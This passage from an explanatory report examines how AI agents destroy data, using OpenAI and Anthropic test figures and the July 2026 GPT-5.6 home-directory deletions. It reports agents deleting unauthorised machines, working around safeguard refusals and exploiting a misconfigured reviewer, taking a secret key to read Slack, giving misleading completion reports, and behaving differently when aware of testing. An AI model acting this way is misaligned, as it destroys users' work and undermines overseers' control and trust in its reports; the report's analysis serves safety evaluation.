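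In one case from real work inside the company, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It ended their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

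The user approved deleting three specific machines, but Sol treated this as approval to delete any three machines it chose. A confirmation request that named the new targets might have caught the mistake, but a label on the delete tool wouldn't have, because Sol was using the right tool.

### GPT-6 Astra in workplace apps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test of destructive actions, in which the model works in realistic apps for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval that applies by default. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

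| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Data disclosed to outsiders | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

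Some category rates are higher than the overall rate, so they evidently refer to different sets of tasks.

Deletion was one of the rarer problems here. Unauthorised payments, messages and disclosures were far more common, and many of these are also irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much less likely to take "potentially destructive actions", a category that includes data loss, unauthorised transactions and other problems. Most of that improvement is in problems other than deletion. With the default policy, Sol and Astra both score zero for destructive actions.

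A model that scores zero may still delete data by mistake. If it has no failures in 500 relevant cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger problem is that the test covers only certain kinds of work. Sol also scored zero with the policy, but by then OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Those deletions happened with different tools and permissions, as described below.

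The Astra and GPT-5.6 cards also can't be joined into one trend, because Astra's zero comes from the workplace test and Sol's 0.83 from the overwriting test. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may behave differently. It isn't among the recent updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which include GPT-6.1 Terra and new versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

### Fifty-four thousand replayed tasks

OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks for Astra too. In 54,218 tasks, Astra's new turn received a grade of 3 or higher 34 times (0.063%), while GPT-5.6 Sol's did 73 times (0.135%).

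These are the closest published figures to a rate for real work, because OpenAI didn't choose the tasks for being dangerous. They aren't deletion rates, though, because grade 3 also includes disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data. None of the four examples OpenAI gives for Astra involves deleted data. In one, the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

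Even at these low rates, someone who runs 1,000 tasks would have about a 47% chance of at least one such flag with Astra and 74% with Sol, if each task carried the same independent risk. Outside OpenAI the risk could be higher or lower, since other users have different tasks, permissions and backups.

The replay has other weaknesses. It tests only one new turn per task, so it can miss damage that builds up over a long session. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could make Astra look safer than it is. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol.

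An earlier replay found a grade 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Sol's rate is more than 13 times as high, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI has since changed its grading and increased the number of behaviours it tracks from six to 11. The comparison in the GPT-5.6 card does support an increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol, because both models continued the same sessions under the same grading.

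### What agents do when something stops them

A safeguard that blocks a dangerous command is useful only if the agent accepts the refusal. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted area. OpenAI tested how models respond when Auto-review refuses a command. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by attempting something very similar. It exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs, while Astra never tried either in the test.

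The models complied less often when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of these runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards for the test. But the behaviour resembles the virtual-machine case, where Sol couldn't carry out the exact request and found a substitute.

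Agents don't always report damage promptly either. In the virtual-machine case, Sol mentioned the possible loss only later. OpenAI has a test for misleading final reports in coding tasks, such as false claims to have completed or checked something. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol gave misleading reports about four times as often as Astra. The tasks were selected to provoke dishonest reports and don't specifically test what a model reports after destroying data.

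### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also found signs in the model's internal activity that the model recognises such actions as transgressions while it takes them. If this is correct, better forecasts of an action's effects won't prevent all such damage, because the model sometimes acts despite recognising the problem. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, but this doesn't rule out permanent deletions made without malice.

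One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview starts from transcripts containing destructive acts and has a model choose the next action again. This is an efficient way to study rare mistakes, because most replays of random sessions would be uneventful. But the result depends on how the transcripts were selected.

Suppose a model destroys something in 30% of the resampled cases. To estimate the share of all sessions in which this happens, Anthropic would also need to know how common such situations are. If they arise in one session in 10,000, they lead to destruction in 0.003% of sessions, compared with 0.3% if they arise in one in 100. The selected transcripts can't be used to estimate how common they are. The transcripts also leave out situations that were harmless with the original model but might not be with a new one.

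Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each make a destructive mistake in 1% of all situations, but never in the same ones. On a test built entirely from A's mistakes, A would look dangerous and B would look perfect. A new model could therefore score better than an old one just because its mistakes are different. OpenAI's overwriting test could have this problem, since it concentrates on a weakness the company had found in its earlier models.

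### The deleted home directories

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI confirmed some of these deletions, according to The Decoder. It said that in "a handful" of cases, users had given the model full access to their computers and were running it without a sandbox, which normally limits what an agent can change. The model tried to change the `$HOME` variable to use it for a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the whole home directory, which OpenAI called "an honest mistake".

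`$HOME` normally points to the user's personal folder, which often holds most of their documents and projects. If an agent believes the variable points to a temporary folder when it still points to the real one, a routine clean-up will delete the user's files. The Cursor agent in the first section made a similar mistake when its script relied on a variable that turned out to be empty.

Codex's default sandbox limits file changes to the project the agent is working on, which should prevent the agent from deleting a home directory. It gives much less protection to the project itself, where an agent can discard a colleague's uncommitted edits without exceeding its permissions.

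How much the users lost is less certain. Two developers complained of irreversible deletions, but The Decoder's account doesn't establish which backups they had. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, adds that the model deleted entire operational databases. That claim comes from developers' reports, and the entry's summary, where it appears, is AI-generated. OpenAI's explanation about `$HOME` accounts for the deleted home directories but doesn't obviously account for the databases.

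OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and changing its documentation to steer users towards safer permission settings. It also promised a fuller account of what had happened.

### Three kinds of damage

News reports often describe any such incident as an AI "destroying" data, but this can mean three different things. The agent may have deleted something without permission, the data may be permanently lost, or the user's task may have become impossible. Each can occur without the others, as several cases from this section and earlier ones show:

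| Case | Did the user allow it? | Is the data lost for good? | Was the task still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol removes work on three wrong virtual machines | No | Possibly, on one machine | Yes, if the right machines still existed |
| GPT-5.6 deletes home directories | No | Two developers say so | Unknown |
| A Claude agent deletes a law professor's syllabus and notes | No | No, he recovered them through Dropbox | Yes, once he had restored them |
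| A Cursor agent overwrites hundreds of images | It could rename them but not overwrite them | Apparently, since the user found no local snapshot | No |
| An agent erases a file from both servers on request | Yes | Yes | The task is complete |

The last row is a version of the file-move example. The deletion is permanent, but nothing has gone wrong.

The first row shows why unauthorised deletion and dead ends need separate measurements. Sol could still have gone back and deleted the machines the user had named. But if the goal also required leaving every other machine alone, as AppWorld's tests for unexpected changes would, the first unrecoverable loss made that goal unreachable.

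OpenAI's tests mainly measure unauthorised damage. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the data a user could have recovered, or how often the original task became impossible. A model could therefore improve on the overwriting test without making its remaining mistakes easier to repair. The recovery tests covered earlier address part of this gap, but with different models and tasks.

### Why incidents don't add up to a rate

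We can't calculate a deletion rate for the July incidents because the published accounts don't give the number of sessions, and "a handful" is only a vague count of deletions. If it means five, the rate would be one deletion in 2,000 sessions for 10,000 sessions with full access, or one in two million for ten million sessions.

The count of deletions is probably incomplete too. Someone who loses a home directory is likely to complain publicly, but someone who restores a file from a backup may not bother. Others may not have noticed that a file is missing. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a lost database.

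Counting articles would overstate the number of deletions, because a dramatic case can be covered several times. The OECD entry, The Decoder's article and eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* all cover the same episode, and eWeek also retells the virtual-machine case from the system card. A popular agent will also be the subject of more reports than a rarely used one, even if it is safer per session.

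The 290 public reports Zhong and colleagues collected have the same limitation. They can show what tends to go wrong when an agent damages files, but not how often this happens, because the collection leaves out sessions without damage. To calculate the rate, a company would have to count its agents' sessions under each permission setting and check a random sample for damage, including sessions nobody complained about.
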